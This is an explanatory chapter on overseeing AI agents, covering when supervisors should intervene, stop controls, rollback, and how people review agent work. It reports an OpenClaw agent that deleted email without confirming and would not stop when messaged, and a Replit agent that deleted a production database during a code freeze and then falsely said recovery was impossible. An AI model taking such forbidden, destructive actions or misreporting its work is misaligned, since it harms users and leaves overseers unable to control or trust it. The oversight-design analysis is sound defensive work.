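If people can't agree on the right moment to intervene, a better test is whether intervening changes the result. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents refund customers, cancel orders, adjust stock and send emails. A program checks the final state of the shop, down to the cent, to decide whether a run succeeded. Because the simulation is deterministic, the researchers can restore the exact state before any step.

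To test an intervention, they restore the shop to its state before the chosen step and run a replacement action instead of the agent's own. The same agent then receives the result and continues alone to the end. They repeat this five times because the agent doesn't always make the same choices.

Some of those runs would have succeeded anyway, since an agent that gets a second try sometimes avoids its earlier mistake. Canale and Soulis therefore add a placebo. They restore the same state, run the agent's original action and let the agent continue, again five times. The score is the difference:

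Causal repair = share of successes with the replacement − share of successes with the original action

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but sent an inadequate email. Several models proposed a corrected email at step 43. All five continuations with a corrected email succeeded, compared with one of five with the original, for a repair of 80 percentage points. Another model instead changed the refund at step 42. None of the five continuations with the changed refund succeeded, compared with three of five with the original, for a repair of −60 points. Without the placebo continuations, which kept the original refund, this change would have seemed to have no effect, rather than to lower the success rate.

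The placebo had a large effect overall. Agents restarted from a random step, with nothing changed, succeeded 27.7% of the time. A team that restarts agents after an interruption and counts every success would wrongly credit its reviewers with these successes.

In the live test, five language models each supervised 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each irreversible action, about 17 times per run on average, the supervisor saw the run so far and decided whether to let the action go ahead or replace it. It could replace only one action per run and didn't know how the run would end. The overall score deducts five points for every intervention.

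In another test, four of the five models were given the complete failed runs, told that the runs had failed, and asked to choose one action to change.

| Supervisor | Repair when supervising live | Repair when explaining afterwards | Successful runs interrupted | Overall live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | Not tested | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
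| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The first two columns of scores cover the 62 failing runs. Every supervisor stepped in on at least 59 of them, so they had little trouble telling that something was wrong. The supervisors differed in when they stepped in and what they did.

GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest live supervisor, although it was among the better models at explaining failures afterwards. On the same runs, its score for live repair was 14.5 points lower than its score for after-the-fact explanation (95% interval, 5 to 23 points). None of the other three models had a reliable gap between the two tests. A team that chooses a supervisor by how well it explains past failures could easily pick the wrong one.

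### Why the earliest moment isn't always the best

GPT-6.1 Sol also intervened earliest, on average 31% of the way through the run. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as the one to change. 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors.

An early intervention, such as telling the agent to read the refund policy, leaves the important decision to the agent. The agent may read the policy and still issue the wrong refund 20 steps later, after the supervisor has used its only chance to step in. A supervisor that steps in later can replace the wrong refund with the right one.

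But timing may not be the whole explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote the least before each decision, about 1,000 tokens, while the two best supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700. It may have chosen poor moments because it thought less about them. Separating the effect of timing from that of deliberation would require making the same supervisor step in at different points.

The test on complete runs gives some further evidence. Thirteen models chose 792 valid interventions between them, which Canale and Soulis grouped by position:

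| Position of the changed step | Interventions | Success with the original action | Success with the replacement | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 62 | 19% | 66% | 47.1 |
| Second quarter | 50 | 5% | 40% | 35.6 |
| Third quarter | 206 | 2% | 29% | 26.8 |
| Last quarter, before the final step | 357 | 9% | 48% | 38.5 |
| Final step | 117 | 0% | 90% | 90.4 |

Early interventions did well here, so stepping in early is not inherently a mistake. The models knew how the run had ended, so they could choose an early step when it was the one that mattered. The high figure for the final step is also misleading, because models mostly chose that step when a single action was missing at the end. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final step of every run reduced its repair from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

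The best time to interrupt is therefore when the reviewer knows what to change and the change can still work. At step 7 of the web shop's run, an uneasy reviewer could stop the agent but couldn't say what was wrong. Just before step 22, the reviewer can see the problem in the list of matched records and correct the rule before the agent deletes anything.

All of these supervisors are language models, and a person might do better or worse. A person can step in more than once and can explain the problem, neither of which the experiment allowed. The explanation "two customers can share an email address" would fix the web shop's rule just as well at step 7 as at step 21, so an early intervention is worth more when it comes with an explanation. But a person is unlikely to read the whole run carefully 17 times.

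The experiment is also small, covering one simulated shop and agents built on small models. The failing runs came from three agents, while 18 of the 25 successful ones came from a stronger fourth agent, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognising the agent's style. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the supervisors raised fewer false alarms on the weaker agents' successful runs (8%) than on the stronger agent's (18%).

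### The latest useful moment

A reviewer who waits for better evidence needs to know how long they can afford to wait:

Latest useful moment = time when the harm becomes permanent − (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose each of the web shop's steps takes 30 seconds. Step 39, which deletes the old database, begins 19 minutes into the run. If the reviewer takes two minutes to notice an alarm and three to decide, and the agent takes 10 seconds to halt, the alarm has to go off by 13 minutes 50 seconds, during step 28. The email at step 34 goes out at 16 minutes 30 seconds, so the alarm has to go off by 11 minutes 20 seconds to stop it. Step 22 finishes at 11 minutes, so a monitor that detects the bad deletion has 20 seconds to raise the alarm in time to stop the email.

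The most thorough measurements of how fast people react come from driving. Researchers time how long drivers take to resume control when a partly self-driving car prompts them to. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster when the prompt was a sound or a vibration.

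Many of those studies put drivers in urgent situations. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) instead let 26 drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds and were typically longer when they had been reading. The slowest drivers matter most here, because a deadline based on the average would be too short for many people.

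Drivers who take over from an automated car also need time to regain control. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

An agent's reviewer will usually be slower than these drivers, because a driver can look up and see the road, while a reviewer has to work out from a log what the agent has done and is about to do. Volunteers who judged a single well-designed approval prompt took about half a minute, and they were already sitting in front of it. A reviewer who is in a meeting may not notice the alarm for an hour.

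The easiest way to gain time is to have the alarm pause the agent at once, so that the person's noticing and deciding no longer use up the time before the harm. At the web shop, this moves the latest useful moment for saving the old database from 13 minutes 50 seconds to 18 minutes 50 seconds. The drawback is an unnecessary pause whenever the alarm is wrong. If a monitor flags 5.6% of harmless runs, as the language model in *StepShield* did, and each false alarm holds up the work for five minutes, the average harmless run takes 17 seconds longer. That short delay is worth accepting if the run contains anything irreversible.

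### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to help with an overfull inbox. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can take messages from the user's phone. Yue told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting email without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Yue had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent. A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows Yue telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until Yue "killed all the processes on the host".

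Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but the real one was much larger. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the inbox's size seems to have triggered compaction (the shortening of a long conversation), and the agent apparently lost the instruction to confirm before acting. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction found in the agent's settings, but wasn't sure whether one had survived. This account rests on Yue's own posts, and nobody has published a log that would confirm the cause.

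Yue noticed the trouble quickly, and stopping the agent would clearly have helped, but the attempt to stop it by message failed. The model may not read a message sent from a phone until it has finished what it is doing, and it may not follow the instruction. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model.

A stop control should act on the harness, which can block further tool calls regardless of what the model outputs. The reviewer must also be able to reach the control from wherever they are likely to be when the alarm goes off. Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent, which kept deleting email in the meantime.

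If compaction was the cause, the test on a small inbox couldn't have revealed the problem, because a short conversation never needs shortening. Teams should test a stop control under the conditions where they will need it, such as a long run with the agent busy and the reviewer away from the desk.

### Stopping halfway

Killing an agent instantly can cause harm of its own if it is in the middle of something. What a sudden stop leaves behind depends on the step:

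| Stop during | What a sudden stop may leave | Safer place to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the records | A partial copy, with the old database intact | Anywhere |
| Deleting duplicates | Some records gone and no list of which | Before the deletion, or after it with a complete list |
| Switching databases | New orders split between two databases | When the whole shop uses the same database |
| Emailing customers | Some customers with a link and some without | Before the first email |

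A safe stopping state is one the system can stay in for as long as the reviewer needs. When an agent is switching a system from an old database to a new one, it is safe to stop before the switch begins or after it is complete. Stopping halfway is unsafe because each new order makes the data harder to sort out. If an alarm goes off mid-switch, letting the agent finish or having a prepared script switch back may be better than freezing everything.

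Good design can shrink these unsafe stretches. A database can run the deletion at step 22 as a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the run is stopped before the transaction is complete, the database discards the unfinished changes. Emails have no equivalent, but the shop can send them in small batches, so stopping after the first batch spares most customers.

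Stopping the agent also doesn't stop work it has already handed to other systems. If the agent has given an email service a list of 10,000 customers, the service will keep sending after the agent stops. Stopping a run completely means blocking new tool calls, canceling jobs that are waiting in other systems, and revoking the agent's passwords and access keys. The time to halt lasts until the run's last effect ends, which can be much later than when the agent stops producing output. It doesn't include the time needed to restore what was lost.

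The web shop could therefore use two controls. A pause would let the current action finish but block new ones, which is right for most alarms. An emergency stop would halt everything immediately, for cases such as a customer data leak, where continuing would do more harm than leaving an operation half finished.

### What the EU AI Act asks of a stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) sets a similar requirement for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and border control. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can step in or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state".

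On a plain reading, a chat message that the model can ignore wouldn't satisfy Article 14's stop requirement, and neither would a button that kills the agent halfway through switching databases. A stop button alone is not enough, because Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output.

But the article doesn't specify how fast the stop has to work or what counts as a safe state, and it requires only what is appropriate and proportionate. A provider could meet the wording with a stop that takes effect after the harm is permanent. Many ordinary agents also fall outside the article, since an assistant that tidies an inbox or moves a shop's customer records probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

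The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. Providers should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

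## Reviewing afterwards and undoing the damage

A stop control limits the damage but doesn't repair it. If the web shop's reviewer halts the run just after step 22, the married couple is still missing a record, and someone has to restore it.

Rollback needs a saved copy of the earlier state, a record of every action since then, and a way to undo each of those actions. Someone also has to find the mistake before the saved copy expires.

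That deadline is easy to set too early. Suppose the shop keeps its old database for an extra four weeks and relies on customers to complain, and each customer has a 1 in 12 chance of logging in during any given week. If the agent deleted one real customer's record, there is a 71% chance that the customer won't log in before the backup is gone. If it deleted five, there is an 18% chance that none of them will. Keeping the backup for 26 weeks lowers the chance of missing a single deleted customer to about 10%. A reviewer who checks the deleted records in the first week doesn't need to wait for complaints.

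### Snapshots, transactions and compensating actions

A snapshot is a copy of the whole system at one moment. Restoring it is simple, but it also erases all the good changes made since. If the shop restores a snapshot two days after switching databases, it gets the deleted customers back and loses two days of orders.

A transaction keeps changes provisional until someone commits them, so a reviewer can discard them before anyone else has relied on them. The drawback is that other users may have to wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) starts from the problem that a long transaction ties up parts of the database and delays the many short ones behind it.

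Their solution, the saga, splits the long transaction into a sequence of short ones that each take effect immediately. Most steps have a compensating transaction that makes up for their effects. Either the whole sequence finishes, or the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software designers, notes that some compensations can run in a different order or in parallel.

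Compensation repairs a change without erasing its history. Other people can see and use the result of each step before the system undoes it. To compensate for step 22, the system inserts the deleted records again, which leaves all the new orders in place. But if a customer whose record was deleted has since opened a new account, the shop now has two records for one person and must merge them.

| Method | What it needs in advance | What can go wrong |
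|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A full copy from before the mistake | Restoring it also removes later good work |
| Transaction | A system that can hold changes back | Others wait while the reviewer decides |
| Compensating action | An undo for each step and the data it uses | Others have already acted on the change |

### GoEX and the case for checking results

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for building agents around undo. It argues that people find it easier to judge a result than to judge code before it runs, so the agent should act first and the person should check afterwards. It concedes that this doesn't suit every task. For an audit report, for example, it may be better to check the process. The paper supports its argument with examples but doesn't test it on people.

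The GoEX prototype offers two kinds of undo. In the first, a language model writes a reverse operation for each action. GoEX can test the action and its reversal on a small mock database in an isolated container, then ask the user for final confirmation. The second relies on tools that already keep old versions. GoEX leaves a database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result, and it uses Git, a version-control system, for files. The second kind gives a stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on a model, but it is slower.

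The mock database is a weak test because the model copies the structure of the real database but not its contents. A reverse operation could work on a few tidy invented records and still fail on the shop's real ones.

For calls to online services, GoEX keeps a table of known reverse operations and has the model write any that are missing. It then records whether each one worked. The aim is for the model to be wrong at most once, though that one failure could still do serious damage.

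Some actions can't be undone. GoEX can reverse the deletion of an email by keeping a local copy, but it can't recall a sent email. For such actions, Patil and colleagues propose damage confinement, limiting what the agent can reach so that the worst case is tolerable. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. The prototype does this crudely, by handing over login details only for services that the user's request mentions by name.

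### What newer systems can undo

Rollback is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Few of those could undo an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why outside effects are harder to undo. An agent's context is only text, so the software can always cut it back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the world.

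*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with compensation. It takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs inside a sandbox. Calls to a remote database go through a proxy, which saves the original rows and records which rows the agent changed or added, in the same transaction as the change. To go back, the system undoes the database changes in reverse order and then restores the local snapshot. The proxy refuses to run any request it can't make undoable. On system and database administration tasks, this added only 1% to 3% to the completion time.

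With overhead that low, a team has little reason not to record undo information. But the prototype's proxy handles only database commands, and it relies on nobody else changing the same data. In the web shop, that condition fails as soon as the first customer places an order in the new database. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

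Other systems apply sagas more directly. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions that a separate agent can reverse. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run. Checking it beforehand matters because a bad undo can do more damage than the original mistake.

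A system can also check the result before it becomes final. For example, an approved database update may also trigger a notification that nobody approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built EffectMatch, described in *Beyond Approved Actions*, which collects an action's lasting changes and, before committing them, compares them with what the application approved. On 206 business tasks, it let every correct run through and stopped every incorrect commit tested. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule for whole tasks, which would commit only if the result meets the task's conditions. Such checks could catch the side effects that Olson's pilots tended to miss, but not the error at step 22, where the agent deletes exactly the records that the approved rule selects.

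### Going back without repeating the mistake

An agent that returns to an earlier state may make the same mistake again. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that lets an agent restart its run from an earlier point of its choice. The system restores the files and the agent's context, then adds a note about what went wrong. They compared versions of the system on 82 engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4.

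| What happens after a failed attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Files and context go back, and the agent gets a note | 87.8% |
| Files and context go back, without a note | 51.2% |
| Only the files go back, with a note | 65.9% |
| Only the context goes back, with a note | 43.9% |

Two of the partial rewinds did worse than no rewind. When only the context is rewound, the agent works from a description of files that have since changed. Anyone who rewinds a conversation with a coding agent should therefore check whether the files were rewound too.

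The full gain may not carry over to ordinary use. After every failed submission, a program showed the agent which requirement it had missed, so nobody had to discover the error. The improvement was smaller on another set of tasks, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The system also restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't undo network requests or changes in other services.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its origin. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The exact split may not hold for agents that change live systems, because a model did the annotation and most of the runs were attempts to answer questions. But it fits the finding that a rewind without a note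 did poorly.

The original mistake also tended to come early, typically 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. The last snapshot before the visible failure will therefore often already contain the mistake. Keeping several snapshots, including one from before the run, is safer.

Going back can also repeat an action that the rollback didn't undo. Ordinary software guards against double payments by giving each request an identifier, so that the payment service can ignore a duplicate. After a restore, an agent writes a new request, and Wang and colleagues warn that its identifier may not match the old one. If the web shop returns to step 33 after emailing its customers, the agent may email them all again. The harness needs to keep a list of actions that have already taken effect outside the system and check it before the agent continues.

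### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out and posting about the results. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under a code freeze. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

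When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". He did get the data back, but the exact procedure isn't clear because Fortune describes the recovery as manual. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation said a rollback covers database changes.

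The saved state and the means to restore it both existed, and Lemkin had noticed the deletion in time. The agent's false answer could still have led a less persistent user to give up, or to rebuild the data by hand while the backup aged. Lemkin told Fortune that the right response, given what AI tools are like, would have been to challenge the agent's account. A written recovery procedure, tested beforehand, is a better safeguard because nobody has to ask the agent.

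Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. The separation probably matters most, because it protects production data even if the agent ignores a code freeze.

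### Thirty-six people and a hidden defect

Lemkin's database was visibly gone. Many mistakes leave a result that looks fine, and then undo is useful only if the reviewer finds them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and in the other two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

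Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort to check:

| How the check ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
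| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, whereas rerunning the supplied example would not. The web shop's reviewer needs a similar test, such as counting the deleted records whose first name differs from that of the record the agent kept. A general request to "check the duplicates" could easily turn up no problems.

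Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. In the second round, more of their checks exposed the defect and they were better at recognising it, but they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed. More experienced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, though the groups had only seven and six people.

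A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so this is weak evidence.

The overall 39% also depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Two thirds of the tasks contained some defect, so participants had more reason to be watchful than someone reviewing a good agent's work. On the other hand, someone reviewing their own company's code would know more about it and have more to lose.

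### Reading the agent's record of its work

A reviewer who can't judge the work from its result alone can read the agent's record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that records its steps as text descriptions and screenshots.

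In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Many participants found the record too long and repetitive to review, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

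Summaries are shorter than the full record but can hide the mistake. The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the gap may be partly due to chance or difficulty. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a reasonable process can still include a mistake in one of its steps.

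For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the record. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
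| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from no longer rejecting right answers. The new display also made participants more confident about the errors they missed. With so few people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just exceeds what chance might produce.

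The researchers wrote the new display's notes by hand from the agent's own record. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. For the web shop, a green tick beside "duplicates removed" would make the agent's mistake more convincing. A display could do better by stating the assumption ("same email address means same customer") and showing the records it affected. Using a language model to search for the mistake isn't a full solution either, since the models tested on failed runs found the decisive step only about half the time at best.

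### Acting unless someone objects

If an action can't be undone, the harness can still delay it. It announces the action, waits for a set time and then carries it out unless the reviewer objects. Some email programs do this by holding each message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. Delaying an action this way is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation associated with Sheridan. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

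During the delay before it is sent, an email is as easy to undo as a draft. But with a veto window, the action goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, and silence doesn't show whether the reviewer agreed or never saw the notice. At the Shanghai hospital, where pharmacists had 30 seconds to object to a prescription, about a fifth of the reviews timed out.

Let a be the chance that the reviewer looks before the window closes, and let q, d and H again be the chance of an error, the catch rate and the harm. A prompt waits until someone answers, so it catches a share d of errors. A veto window catches only ad. Compared with a prompt, it therefore adds this much expected harm:

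Extra harm = q(1 − a)dH

With q = 0.01, a = 0.8, d = 0.5 and H = $10,000, the extra harm is $10. The window is better only if it saves more than $10 worth of waiting time. A longer window raises a, but it doesn't help when the reviewer looks and misses the mistake.

Silence can reasonably count as consent when the harness has confirmed that the notice reached someone on duty, and that person has enough time to read it and object. An objection must also stop the action without relying on the agent to comply. A wrong action should do only limited harm, and waiting for an answer should cause a real problem. A routine reply to a customer who expects an answer the same day might qualify, but not if the window for objecting is an hour starting at midnight, when nobody is there to object.

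The deletion at step 39 can wait for an explicit yes. The email at step 34 may be more urgent because customers need new passwords, but sending it could do more than limited harm, so the shop should wait for an explicit yes there too.

### What later review can replace

Later review can replace approval prompts for actions that the shop knows how to undo, if someone has tested the undo and the saved data is kept until the review is over. Even if reviewers caught only 39% of mistakes, as in the study of silent defects, later review would cost about $61 per action in the earlier cost comparison, compared with $87 for a prompt.

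Reviewing afterwards can't replace a well-settled plan or a check before an irreversible action. It also can't make up for the harm people experience before the repair, such as a customer being unable to log in for a week.

At step 22, the harness could copy each deleted record, along with the record the agent kept in its place, into a separate table that the shop stores for six months. The agent could then carry on without a prompt. The reviewer could check the pairs with different first names and reinsert any real customers, even after the switch, without losing new orders.

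## Picking a moment that suits the reviewer

The web shop's reviewer can look through the deleted records on any quiet afternoon in the next six months. An approval prompt is harder to put off, because the run may pause until someone answers it. But the reviewer has other work, and a prompt that arrives in the middle of it disrupts that work as well as taking time to answer.

### What an interruption does to memory

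*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who were partway through their preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxi instructions. After the call, the crew never went back to the checklist, and they took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that people forget what they were about to do in the same way that they forget anything else. Each goal has a level of activation, which rises when the person thinks of the goal and decays afterwards, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, write this as:

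Activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since the goal was formed. In this model, someone who concentrates on a goal for one second calls it to mind about 10 times, which gives an activation of 2.3. After a 30-second interruption, the activation drops to 0.6, and the goal of the interrupting task is fresher. The person then needs a cue to recall the old goal, such as a half-finished line on the screen. The cue has to be there both when they stop and when they come back.

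The time spent rebuilding the goal can be measured as a resumption lag, the time between finishing the interrupting task and taking the first action in the old one. Trafton's team measured it in 17 employees of a US Navy laboratory, who planned simulated tank missions and had to break off 30 times to classify objects on a radar screen. Eight of them got an eight-second warning before each interruption. In the first of three sessions, the warning shortened the lag by about four seconds, but by the third session the people who got no warning had learned to resume just as fast. Saving four seconds doesn't justify an eight-second warning, though Trafton and colleagues think a warning of one or two seconds might work equally well.

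Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also found that people resumed a task faster when they had a chance to prepare for the interruption, and more slowly when the visual cues changed during it. So a prompt should leave the reviewer's screen as it was, and an agent shouldn't edit a file that the reviewer has open. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. It is therefore better to set aside time for a review that needs real thought than to fit it between other tasks.

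### Waiting for a break

If an interruption is disruptive because the person has a lot in mind, it should be less disruptive between two pieces of work. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, tested this with 12 people who planned routes, edited a document and sorted email. The researchers had earlier used pupil size to find the points in these tasks where mental workload was lowest and highest. At a chosen moment, a news article appeared over the work, and the participant had to pick a title for it before continuing.

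| Moment of interruption | Average time to resume |
|---|---|
| Break with the lowest workload | 2.06 s |
| Random | 5.66 s |
| Point with the highest workload | 6.69 s |

The good moments were usually only a few seconds away from the bad ones, so software wouldn't have to delay a request for long. But some of the good moments fell just before the person saved a finished document, when they had almost nothing left to remember. Interrupting at a break in the middle of a long programming task may help less.

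In an earlier experiment, reported in *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) interrupted 16 students while they edited text, summarised videos and searched the web. The students found interruptions more annoying and frustrating at moments predicted to be bad than at moments predicted to be good. Timing had no reliable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly the students resumed them, although the log recorded only whole seconds. Compared with interruptions at random moments, which is when ordinary prompts arrive, those at predicted good moments reliably reduced only the feeling of time pressure.

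The size of the effect on annoyance is also unclear. Adamczyk and Bailey report it once as a 56% rise from good to bad moments and once as a 56% reduction from bad to good. One of these must be wrong, because a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% reduction.

### Faster work under more stress

People can adapt to interruptions, but doing so has downsides. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager with 12 emails to answer. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message.

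| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails | 22.8 min | 20.3 min | 20.6 min |
| Average length of an email | 31.5 words | 29.2 words | 30.2 words |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

The times exclude the interruptions, so the participants didn't necessarily finish earlier. They worked about 10% faster between interruptions, partly by writing less, and reported more stress, frustration and effort after only about 20 minutes. Questions on the same topic disrupted them as much as unrelated ones, which suggests that a prompt can disrupt a reviewer even when it's about a project they're already working on.

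The unchanged error count is only mildly reassuring, because Mark and colleagues counted typos and misspelled names. A reviewer who reads less of each request to make up for lost time could miss a wrong deletion without making a typo.

### Four ways to deliver a request

McFarlane compared four ways to interrupt someone. McFarlane's example was an operator who guides a drone while eight software agents search for information relevant to its mission. The experiment's 36 participants played a video game in which they caught characters jumping from a building. They also had to match coloured shapes, which arrived 80 times in each four-and-a-half-minute trial.

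| Method | In the experiment | Equivalent for an agent's request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The shapes replaced the game at once | A prompt covers the reviewer's work | Promptest answers, most keying errors |
| Negotiated | A flash announced them and the player chose when to switch | A badge shows that a request is waiting | Best game play, but late answers and more left undone |
| Mediated | Software held them until few characters were in the air | Software guesses when the reviewer is free | Game play no better than with immediate, but few left undone |
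| Scheduled | They appeared every 25 seconds | Requests arrive together at fixed times | Fewest switches, worst game play |

McFarlane prints the scores of one participant, who saved 80 of 118 characters without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, unless small delays matter.

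For an agent's reviewer, the shape-matching results matter more than the game results, because the matches represent the decisions that someone else is waiting for. Players made more wrong matches with immediate interruptions than with any other method. But they also attempted more matches that way, and when errors were measured as a share of attempts, only the difference between immediate and scheduled interruptions was statistically reliable. This is weak evidence that people judge a request better when it doesn't interrupt other work, and matching shapes is also far simpler than judging a command.

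Scheduled delivery probably looks worse here than it would in an office, where a reviewer's half-written document stays as it was during an interruption. The game couldn't pause, so characters kept falling out of sight while the player worked through about seven queued matches.

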